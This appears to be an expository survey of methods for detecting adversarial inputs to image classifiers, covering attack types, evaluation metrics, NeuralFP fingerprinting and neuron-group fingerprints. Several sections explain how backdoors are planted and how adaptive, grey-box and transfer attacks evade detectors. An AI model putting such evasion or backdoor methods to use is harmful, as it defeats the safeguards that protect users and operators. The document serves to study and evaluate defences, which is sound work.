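# Detecting adversarial inputs to neural networks: fingerprints, gradient tests and analysis of the weights

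## What adversarial inputs are and what a detector can look at

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that a neural network gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, and the attacker changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. A network that recognised the object in the original photograph then returns a different label, often with high confidence. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, sort the defences into two groups: classifiers built to answer correctly even on altered inputs, and tests that flag altered inputs while leaving the classifier unchanged.

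Tests of the second sort differ in what they examine. Some use the network's output or its internal activity on the suspect input. Others use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if, for example, the input or the weights changed slightly. A separate family of methods examines the network's weights without any suspect input. What a method examines largely determines which attacks it can detect, especially when the fault is in the network and the input looks ordinary.

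### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of parameters, the weights and biases learned in training. For an image, x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds its biases and applies a simple non-linear function; the results are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

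*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. For an input x that the network classifies correctly, x′ is adversarial if the network puts it in another class, x′ is still a valid input, and the distance between x and x′ is at most some limit ε. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

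Two distances are the most common in the literature. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it still allows an attacker to alter every pixel slightly. A third distance, L0, counts the altered pixels. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use typical limits of 8/255 in L-infinity and 3.0 in L2. These limits allow different amounts of change. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, holds 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive.

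Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the model's score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 9.6, although each input changes by at most about 3% of its range. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

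### The attacks that experiments use

Finding an adversarial example is much like training, except that, as Fisher and colleagues put it, the input and the parameters switch roles. Training holds the data fixed and moves θ to lower the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label y. An attacker holds θ fixed and moves x, either to raise the loss on the true label or to lower it on a chosen wrong one. Seven attacks recur in experiments on detectors:

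- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
- **BIM**, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated steps and projects each result back into the permitted region; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restart it from many random points there.
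- **JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, keeps L0 small by altering only the few pixels that do most to raise the target class.
- **DeepFool** treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- **CW**, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, minimises the distance from x plus a weighted penalty on the logits, and has a confidence setting, κ, that pushes x′ further into the wrong class.
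- **AutoAttack**, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with nothing to tune: two self-adjusting forms of PGD, a boundary attack named FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

These attacks differ a good deal in strength. Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM for speed, not to find the smallest change that fools the network, so success against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence.

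### A score, a threshold and the rarity of attacks

An input detector has a score s(x), which should be higher for adversarial inputs than for clean ones, and a threshold τ. It rejects x when s(x) ≥ τ. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network alongside the classifier. Their score is 1 minus the probability that the second network assigns to the class the classifier predicted. They set the threshold for each class at the 95th percentile of clean inputs' scores, so the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs rejected, is about 5%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs rejected at the same threshold.

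Lowering τ raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every τ gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a usable threshold. For example, one detector might score half of all adversarial inputs above every clean input and the other half no differently from clean inputs. Another might score half of the clean inputs below every adversarial input and fail to distinguish the rest from attacks. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the first catches just over half the attacks and the second catches 2%. For this sort of reason, Carlini and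 Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 99% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The detector catches 99 attacks but also flags 9,999 clean inputs, so slightly under 1% of its alarms are real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

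*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer systems, and argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. The rate needed depends on how rare attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless cases. When 1% of cases are attacks, its precision, the share of interventions that are justified, is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate must also be ten times lower to keep precision about the same. A detector's AUROC does not change as attacks become rarer, so it does not reflect the loss of precision.

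*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds that precision depends as much on which harmless cases a test includes as on how rare attacks are, because harmless cases that resemble attacks cause more false alarms. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside the detection rate, and measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that an operator could tolerate.

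### Four things to read

A detection method can use four sources of evidence. The first is the output or the activations that an input x produces. The second is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which measures how the loss changes as x changes with the weights fixed. The third is the weight gradient, ∇_θL, which measures how the loss on this single x changes as the weights change. The fourth is the weights θ alone, which can be examined without any input.

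A logistic model with two inputs and no bias is small enough to show all four. With weights w = (4, −3), the model computes one logit, z = 4x₁ − 3x₂, and the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The clean input x = (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class 1, and the model classifies it correctly, with a logit of 0.5 and p of 0.62. An attacker using FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers the first value and raises the second, which gives x′ = (0.4, 0.6). The logit falls by 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7, to −0.2, and the prediction flips to class 0. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for a logistic model, meaning that no other change within the same L-infinity limit increases the loss more.

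With cross-entropy loss, this model's input gradient is (p − y)w and its weight gradient is (p − y)x. A detector does not have the true label at run time, so y here is the class the model predicts.

| What the method reads | Clean input (0.5, 0.5) | Adversarial input (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: the logit z | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Output: predicted class and its probability | class 1, 0.62 | class 0, 0.55 |
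| Input gradient | (−1.51, 1.13), length 1.89 | (1.80, −1.35), length 2.25 |
| Weight gradient | (−0.19, −0.19), length 0.27 | (0.18, 0.27), length 0.32 |
| Weights alone | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |

The model's confidence in its answer is lower on the adversarial input, and both gradients are longer. A detector could use the confidence or the length of either gradient as a score. But a genuine input could also be (0.4, 0.6), and it would get the same score. Detection can work only to the extent that adversarial inputs tend to fall where genuine ones rarely do, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

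With a single layer, the gradients give a detector little information beyond the output, since both gradients are p − y multiplied by something already known. A deep network's gradients provide more, because the weight gradient at each layer combines the activations entering that layer with an error signal passed back from the output. The whole gradient has one entry for every parameter, often millions.

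A weight-gradient test checks the input x, but it is often mistaken for a test of the model because the weight gradient lies in parameter space. The gradient has as many entries as θ and describes a direction in which the weights could be moved. The test leaves the weights unchanged, however, and has to run again for each new input because the gradient depends on x. Weight analysis gives one result for the model before any input arrives. Changing the input therefore changes the weight-gradient row in the table but not the bottom row.

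### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in what they know. In a black-box attack, they know neither the model's parameters nor the detector's secrets, and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, they know the parameters but not the detector's secrets. In a white-box attack, they know both. Black-box attacks can still succeed because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to create adversarial examples, and send them to the real target.

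Terms for what an attacker knows vary between papers. Carlini and Wagner (2017) separate zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Their zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. Their limited-knowledge attacker, which they also call "black-box", knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. Other authors would call that attacker grey-box.

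An attacker who knows every parameter may still run ordinary PGD against the classifier and ignore the detector, which is called a static attack. An adaptive attack takes the detector into account. It usually does this by adding the detector's score to the loss it minimises, so that it searches for an x′ that fools the classifier and also keeps the score under the detector's threshold. Fisher and colleagues describe a cruder method that needs no gradient from the detector, in which the attacker runs a copy of the whole system offline, produces many adversarial examples, and sends only the ones that pass. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published detectors, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows whether the attack was static or adaptive.

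### Backdoors

Everything so far assumes that the model is sound and the attacker changes only the input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first tampers with the model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor as a hidden association in a model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a sticker, a faint pattern, a slight warping of the image or a pair of glasses. It need not be small, so the distance limits that define an adversarial example do not apply. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A good backdoor has a high success rate and leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged.

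Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In the early BadNets attack, they stamp a patch on a few training images and relabel them. Attackers can also edit the weights of a finished model before someone else downloads it, or flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. Cleaning the training set doesn't prevent either of these last two attacks.

The small logistic model can also carry a backdoor. Suppose it has a third input that is 0 in all ordinary data, and an attacker sets the weight on that input to 10. The model's answers on ordinary inputs stay the same. For example, (0.2, 0.8, 0) has a logit of −1.6, so the model picks class 0 with probability 0.83. With the trigger on, the input becomes (0.2, 0.8, 1), the logit rises to 8.4, and the model picks class 1 with probability 0.9998. Then p − y is almost zero and both gradients nearly vanish, so a detector that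 looks for uncertain answers or large gradients would rate this input as unusually clean. On ordinary inputs, the output and the weight gradient don't reveal the backdoor either, since the third entry of the weight gradient is zero whenever the third input is. The input gradient does contain a clue. In a one-layer model it is a multiple of the weights, so its third entry, 10(p − y), is the largest in size even when the trigger is absent. The same large entry is visible in the weights themselves, (4, −3, 10), without running any input. Backdoors in real networks may also leave marks in the weights, though seldom in a single number that a person could spot.

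## NeuralFP: a response pattern trained into the network

NeuralFP, short for neural fingerprinting, is an input detector that the defender prepares while training the classifier. Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues describe it in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*. They train a network to respond in a set way to certain small changes in a genuine image. At run time, the defender makes the same changes to each new input and checks whether the network responds as expected. Training fixes the response only around genuine images, so the defender hopes the network will respond differently around an adversarial input.

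The test uses the network's output at the input and at several points close to it. It therefore measures something similar to the input gradient along a few chosen directions.

### How training and testing work

A fingerprint is a pair (Δx, Δy), where Δx is a change to the input and Δy is the change in output that should follow. The defender picks N input changes and uses them for all K classes, but stores a separate response for each class. Δyᵢⱼ is how the output should change when the i-th input change is applied to an image of class j.

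The method measures responses on normalised logits, φ(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, where h(x) is the list of logits and ‖h(x)‖ is its Euclidean length. Without the division, the network could meet its targets simply by making its weights larger. The measured response to an input change is F(x, Δx) = φ(x + Δx) − φ(x). There are four steps:

1. Draw N input changes Δxᵢ at random, with each pixel's change uniform between −ε and ε. A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is N = 30 and ε = 0.003, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale.
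2. Choose the responses. In the basic version for ten classes, Δyᵢⱼ is −0.75 for class j and +0.25 for each of the other nine.
3. Train the network on L₀ + αL_fp. L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, α sets the balance, and the fingerprint loss is L_fp = Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxᵢ) − Δyᵢₖ‖², where k is the true class of x.
4. At run time, compute D(x, j) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(x, Δxᵢ) − Δyᵢⱼ‖ for every class j. Accept x if D(x, j) ≤ τ for at least one class, and otherwise reject it.

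Suppose an image belongs to class 1, and its normalised logits are 0.974 for class 1 and 0.075 for each of the other nine classes. The stored response changes these to 0.224 for class 1 and 0.325 for the others, so a change to the image too small to see should make class 1 the least likely answer. If the network responds exactly this way to all N changes, D is 0 for class 1 and 1.41 for every other class. If the network did not respond, D would be 1.06 for every class, so τ has to be well below that.

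Networks trained with fingerprints classified test images about as accurately as the same networks without them, even though training for such large responses to tiny changes could be expected to harm the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (March 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports test accuracy with fingerprints of about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

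The acceptance rule is looser than necessary because it accepts a match with any class. An image that the classifier labels "truck" can pass if its responses fit the fingerprints for "bird".

All classes share the same input changes, so the test needs only N + 1 forward passes: one for the input itself, which the classifier needs anyway, and one for each changed copy. Dathathri and colleagues give the number of passes as O(NK), but the comparisons with the K stored responses are subtractions, which take little compute. With N = 30, checking an image takes 31 passes instead of one, although a defender can run them together as a batch. Training needs the extra passes too.

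### What the theorem for linear classifiers covers

For a linear classifier, Dathathri and colleagues determine exactly which inputs the test accepts. They use a support vector machine, which predicts +1 or −1 depending on which side of a flat boundary x lies on, and assume the boundary separates the training data perfectly. The measured response in this case is the change in the predicted sign.

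The test uses four fingerprints, each a move at right angles to the boundary. A negative example should keep its label when moved towards the boundary by the distance from the boundary to the closest negative example, and change its label when moved by the distance to the farthest one. The fingerprints for positive examples mirror these. According to the theorem, the test then rejects any input that is closer to the boundary than every genuine example on its side, or farther away than all of them.

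In one dimension, let the boundary be at 0, with genuine negatives between −3 and −1 and genuine positives between 1 and 3. On both sides, the smallest distance to the boundary is 1 and the largest is 3. A negative should keep its label after a move of +1 and change it after a move of +3, and a positive should do the same for moves of −1 and −3.

| Input | After +1 | After +3 | After −1 | After −3 | Result |
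|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, a genuine negative | same label | changes | same label | same label | accepted as negative |
| −0.5 | changes | changes | same label | same label | rejected |
| −4 | same label | same label | same label | same label | rejected |
| +2, pushed there from −2 | same label | same label | same label | changes | accepted as positive |

The last row shows a successful attack. The attacker has moved a negative example to +2, where the classifier labels it positive and the responses match those for a genuine positive.

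This blind spot arises because a linear classifier's output depends only on an input's signed distance from the boundary. If two inputs are at the same signed distance, every possible Δx changes the output by the same amount for both, so no choice of fingerprints can distinguish them. In one dimension, an input at +2 is identical to a genuine positive, and no detector could reject it without also rejecting genuine data. With more dimensions, the attacker's input may be far from all genuine data in a direction parallel to the boundary, and the fingerprints still accept it. Dathathri and colleagues suggest also checking the distance to the nearest genuine example of that class, though they acknowledge in the March 2018 version that this could take a lot of computation.

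The theorem still limits small attacks. In the example, an attacker can flip the label of a negative at −1 by moving it slightly more than 1, but has to move it by 2 to escape detection. An attacker limited to moves shorter than 2 can't do both for any negative example.

No comparable result has been proved for deep networks, where the defender draws the Δx at random. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate the deep case with a small network that separates two round clusters of points in a plane. Trained normally, the network learned an almost straight boundary. Trained with fingerprints, it learned pockets of low fingerprint loss around the two clusters, so the test could reject points off to the side that the linear version would accept. Whether such pockets fit as tightly around photographs has to be tested experimentally.

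### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

Dathathri and colleagues tested a five-layer network on MNIST, a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, and an AlexNet, an older and larger design, on MiniImagenet-20. The last dataset has 20 classes of full-size photographs, and the network reached 91.1% accuracy on it. The attacker knew the weights but made no use of the fingerprints, so these attacks were static. The researchers compared NeuralFP with three detectors that read a finished network's activations or outputs:

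- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), from *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), estimates in each layer how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input, and passes the estimates to a small trained classifier.
- Kernel density, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), measures how densely training examples surround the input in the space of the last hidden layer, and treats low density as suspicious.
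- Bayesian uncertainty, from the same paper, runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off and treats large variation in the answers as suspicious.

The table gives the AUROC for each attack. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-b always runs for 50 steps.

| Dataset and detector | FGSM | JSMA | BIM-a | BIM-b | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, NeuralFP | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 0.9974 |
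| MNIST, LID | 0.9968 | 0.9636 | 0.9905 | 0.9972 | 0.9866 |
| MNIST, kernel density | 0.8184 | 0.6669 | 0.9939 | 0.9984 | 0.9694 |
| MNIST, Bayesian uncertainty | 0.2721 | 0.1227 | 0.0655 | 0.2330 | 0.1909 |
| CIFAR-10, NeuralFP | 0.9996 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 | 0.9995 | 0.9887 |
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.8238 | 0.8993 | 0.8251 | 0.9161 | 0.9332 |
| CIFAR-10, kernel density | 0.6276 | 0.8454 | 0.6908 | 0.8966 | 0.9077 |
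| CIFAR-10, Bayesian uncertainty | 0.7173 | 0.8495 | 0.8223 | 0.0326 | 0.8989 |
| MiniImagenet-20, NeuralFP | 0.9996 | – | – | 0.9968 | – |

NeuralFP has the highest figure in every column for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers ran no other detector on MiniImagenet-20, and they left out the JSMA and CW attacks there because these took too much computation.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the baselines were weak. All three were set up using only FGSM examples, yet Bayesian uncertainty scored just 0.27 against FGSM on MNIST. It scored 0.03 against BIM-b on CIFAR-10, which means that adversarial inputs almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones, probably because 50 steps move an image so far into the wrong class that the network becomes very sure of it. When the researchers trained LID on each attack it would face, it scored slightly higher than NeuralFP against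 CW on CIFAR-10, with 0.9894, but stayed at about 0.82 against FGSM and BIM-a. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network. NeuralFP's AUROC against such attacks was at least 0.993.

NeuralFP's own figures also need some care, because each comes from 1,328 test images minus those that the network misclassified. At 85% accuracy, this removes about 200 CIFAR-10 images of a kind that a detector in use would have to handle. The figures are also for the best N and ε found in a search, although the choice seems to matter little. Over 32 random sets of fingerprints on CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC for every attack was between 0.98 and 1, with a standard deviation below 0.01. Larger input changes made CW harder to detect, with detection falling by about 4 to 8 percentage points as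 ε grew more than tenfold. The paper suggests that CW makes smaller changes than the other attacks, and that coarse fingerprints miss them.

Even an AUROC of 0.9887, the lowest for NeuralFP in the table, does not by itself give the detection rate at 1% false positives.

### The attack that brought detection down to chance

An attacker who knows the fingerprints can add the fingerprint loss to the attack's objective. In March 2018, Dathathri and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.988 on CIFAR-10 against a CW attack adapted in this way. They concluded that NeuralFP was robust to a white-box attacker, but left open whether a stronger attack could fool it.

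The later version of the paper includes a wider set of adaptive attacks: FGSM, BIM-b, two forms of CW, and SPSA, which works without computing gradients. Against these, the AUROC stayed between 0.950 and 0.9999 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dathathri and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for NeuralFP that lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 while changing no pixel by more than 0.031, roughly the usual 8/255. They do not name the dataset for this result, but they describe the adversarial examples as virtually indistinguishable from real ones.

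Zheng (2018), in the December talk *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, said that the best published attacks still failed but that unpublished ones were starting to work. Against the unpublished attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.70 with a distortion limit of 0.25, and below 0.5 with a limit of 1. The attack in the later paper needed far less distortion.

The detector's AUROC fell from above 0.95 to 0.5 even though the detector had not changed. Standard attacks had failed to find images that fool both the classifier and the detector, although such images already existed. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this failure to the way the attacks searched, since progress toward fooling one kept undoing progress toward fooling the other.

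The earlier results had shown signs of this. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.9996 against static FGSM and 0.9999 against adaptive FGSM, so knowing the fingerprints had not helped the attacker. In Zheng's talk, adaptive CW attacks with 20,000 steps and no limit on distortion still left the AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96. But an attacker with no limit on distortion can always win by replacing the picture with a genuine picture of something else. An attack that can't find a solution known to exist provides poor evidence that none exists under a tighter limit.

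Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the general reason for distrusting such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers developed and tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so there is a good chance that they will work badly on a new defence. NeuralFP's evaluators went beyond standard attacks at default settings by adding the fingerprint loss and searching for a good weighting, but this still wasn't enough.

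The successful attack takes 50,000 steps per image, which would mean about 1.5 million forward passes with 30 fingerprints. That much computation would deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, though probably not someone who needs only one.

There appears to be no published independent test of NeuralFP against a white-box attacker. Both the evidence for the method and the strongest evidence against it come from its inventors. A student project by ptrcarta, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Via Neural Fingerprinting*, set out to reproduce the paper for the ICLR Reproducibility Challenge.

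### Can the fingerprints serve as a secret key?

A white-box attack requires the fingerprints, which the defender can keep secret. Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. Dathathri and colleagues treat the exact fingerprints as the key, and assume the attacker knows the weights and the distribution from which the defender drew the fingerprints.

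This grey-box test also used random responses, with each entry of Δy drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker could not compute the true fingerprint loss, so at every step the attack drew new fingerprints from the same distribution and tried to lower their average loss. This approach, known as expectation over transformation, had already broken several defences that relied on randomness. It failed against NeuralFP on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 1.00 with both Δx and Δy hidden and 0.9985 when the attacker knew Δy.

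These figures come from 100 images in a single dataset. Even if the detector caught every attack in a sample of 100, it could still miss as many as 3% of attacks overall.

A bigger problem is that the attack had little chance of succeeding when both parts were hidden. The random entries of Δy average zero, so the expected value of ‖F − Δy‖² is ‖F‖² plus a constant. The attacker can lower this value only by making F smaller, which leads towards an image around which the network does not respond. Such an image has a D of about 0.9 and fails the test, because the detector requires a specific, large response. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over possible keys is a bad way to attack NeuralFP, but it leaves open whether an attacker without the key could succeed another way.

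Another experiment in the same paper suggests that better attacks exist. The attacker knew the distribution of the fingerprints, but not the fingerprints themselves or the network's weights. The attacker trained three substitute networks with their own fingerprints, used the successful white-box attack on them, and sent the resulting images to the real network. About 45% of the images failed to fool the real classifier. On the rest, NeuralFP's AUROC was 0.947, lower than in either grey-box test. An attacker who also has the weights could do the same, and could discard the images that fail before sending any. So the grey-box figures of 0.9985 and 1.00 are probably too optimistic.

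The same researchers also used random search to test the defense against attacks that only send queries. They sampled points around 150 test images and found none that both fooled the classifier and had a small fingerprint loss. The main text reports over a billion points, but the appendix's figures add up to about 125 million. A real query attack uses each answer to choose the next query, so the failure of random sampling is weak evidence that such an attack would fail.

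Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that an attacker who can query the system cannot learn anything about it.

NeuralFP does not easily meet the first condition because the network learns the fingerprints during training, so replacing them means retraining it. Some designers of keyed defences find that acceptable. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a key that the defender replaces by retraining the model. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which presents a detector based on a network's activations, suggests that a vendor could sell versions of a product with different keys, so that an attack developed on one version would fail on another. Retraining a small image classifier takes modest computation, but retraining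 a large model, or training a network for each of thousands of devices with its own key, would take a lot.

A secret kept outside the classifier can be replaced without changing the classifier's weights. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) make a second version of each image by rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. They then compare this version with the classifier's own representation of the image. Fisher and colleagues also use randomness, but to choose among many detectors.

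It is less clear whether NeuralFP meets the second condition. Dathathri and colleagues argue that guessing the fingerprints is hopeless. Even if the attacker knew every Δx, and every entry of Δy were either +1 or −1, there would be on the order of 2^NK combinations to search, or 2³⁰⁰ for 30 fingerprints and ten classes. But an attacker who has the weights could instead search for the fingerprint directions, because training has made the network respond consistently to the same N directions around genuine images. The paper does not test this attack, so its difficulty is unknown.

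Whether the fingerprints stay secret also depends on where the detector runs. The March 2018 version notes that an attacker with access to the machine running the network could read them from its memory. The defender should assume this will happen on a phone or in a car. The fingerprints are safer on a remote server, but the weights are usually hidden there too, and hiding the weights may provide most of the protection.

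### Poisoned data and edited weights

NeuralFP assumes that the defender controls training and that the training data are sound. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use the method without training the model further. Dathathri and colleagues mention data poisoning as a separate kind of attack but do not test it. In a BadNets attack, the training set includes images stamped with a trigger and labeled with the attacker's chosen class. The fingerprint loss applies to these images too, so the network would learn that class's fingerprints around images that carry the trigger. At run time, NeuralFP would probably accept a triggered input as a genuine member of that class.

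Editing the weights after training, however, might disturb the network's responses around ordinary images. The detector would then reject clean inputs, and a defender who noticed the jump in false alarms would have a reason to inspect the model. An attacker who had the fingerprints could check for this before releasing the edited model, and adjust the edit until the responses on clean images were back to normal.

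## Random groups of neurons as fingerprints

NeuralFP requires the defender to train the network, but Fisher and colleagues propose another kind of fingerprint that works with an already trained classifier and leaves its weights unchanged. Each fingerprint is the average activation of a small random group of neurons in the network's last layers. The defender records the usual value of each average for genuine images of a class, then flags an image if its averages don't fit the class that the network assigns to it.

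The method relies on traces of the original image surviving the attack. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a goldfish until the network labels it "toucan". The attacker changes the image as little as possible, which mostly shifts the activations that determine the label. Fisher and colleagues suppose that many other neurons carry some information about the class but have little influence on the label, and that these still respond roughly as they would to a goldfish. One such neuron is weak evidence, but the average activation of several dozen may differ noticeably from its usual value for toucans.

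A detector has to compare an input's activations with those of genuine members of the predicted class. Suppose an attack alters an image of a goldfish so that the network classifies it as a toucan. A neuron that the attack doesn't affect has the same activation for both versions of the image, so it can't distinguish between them, but it can distinguish the altered goldfish from a real toucan.

### Choosing and combining the groups

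Let A(x) be the list of all activations in the last few layers for an image x, and let A(x, j) be its j-th entry. A fingerprint is a random set S of 50 positions in this list, and its value for x is F(x) = (1/50) Σ A(x, j), summed over the positions j in S. For each class, the defender needs genuine images of that class and images of other classes that a targeted attack has altered so that the network assigns them to it. The defender runs all of these images through the network once and stores the activations in a table. Testing another fingerprint then only requires averaging 50 columns of the table, so the defender can try 100,000 fingerprints for every class.

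Most random groups turn out to be of little use, because their values for clean and attacked images overlap almost completely. The defender keeps the groups with a large Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation within the two sets:

d = |μ_clean − μ_attacked| / s

Even a group with d = 1 is a poor detector by itself. If both sets of values follow normal curves with the same spread, it catches only about 9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Twenty such groups together would catch about 98% if they were independent.

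For each class, Fisher and colleagues fit one normal curve to each fingerprint's clean values and another to its attacked values. They then try three ways of combining the fingerprints. For the likelihood ratio, they take the heights of both curves at the observed value, divide the clean height by the attacked height, and multiply the results across all fingerprints. They reject the image if the product is too low. The vote counts the fingerprints for which the attacked curve is higher. The anomaly score uses only the clean curves and rejects images with improbable values. It needs no attacked examples, but without them the defender can't calculate Cohen's d to filter the groups.

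Two fingerprints with made-up means show how the rules differ. Every curve here has a standard deviation of 0.10.

| | Clean mean | Attacked mean | Value for the new image | Clean height ÷ attacked height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Fingerprint 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.13 |

When the spreads are equal, the logarithm of the ratio is [(F − μ_attacked)² − (F − μ_clean)²] / 2s². For the first fingerprint this is (0.0004 − 0.0196) / 0.02 = −0.96, so the ratio is 0.38. The product of the two ratios is 0.43, so these values are about 2.3 times as likely for an attacked image as for a clean one. The vote is tied at one each. The anomaly score is in the normal range, because the values are only 1.4 and 0.5 standard deviations from their clean means.

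### The ImageNet test

The experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and two networks: Inception V3, which is convolutional, and ViT, a transformer. For each category, Fisher and colleagues used 400 clean and 400 attacked images to choose the best 20 of 100,000 groups, then tested them on another 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The table gives the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Iterative FGSM is another name for BIM.

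| Network and attack | Likelihood ratio | Vote | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, iterative FGSM | 98.7% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Inception V3, PGD | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| ViT, iterative FGSM | 96.9% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| ViT, PGD | 96.5% | 96.8% | 95.0% |

These detection rates are more informative than an AUROC on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because they are measured on full-size photographs at a stated and fairly low false-positive rate. On ViT, however, the vote slightly beats the likelihood ratio at the same false-positive rate, which no rule could do if the normal curves were right and the fingerprints independent. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 100,000 attacked test images, so the statistical model is probably a little wrong for ViT.

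The choice of images made the task easier. Fisher and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly with at least 50% confidence, so the false-positive rate leaves out clean images that the network misclassified or was unsure about, which a detector in use would have to handle. They say the images came from ImageNet's validation data, but they used 500 images per category and the standard validation set has only 50. Most of the clean images must have come from somewhere else, presumably the training set. A network tends to respond more typically to images it was trained on, so the false-positive rate on new photographs could be higher than 1%.

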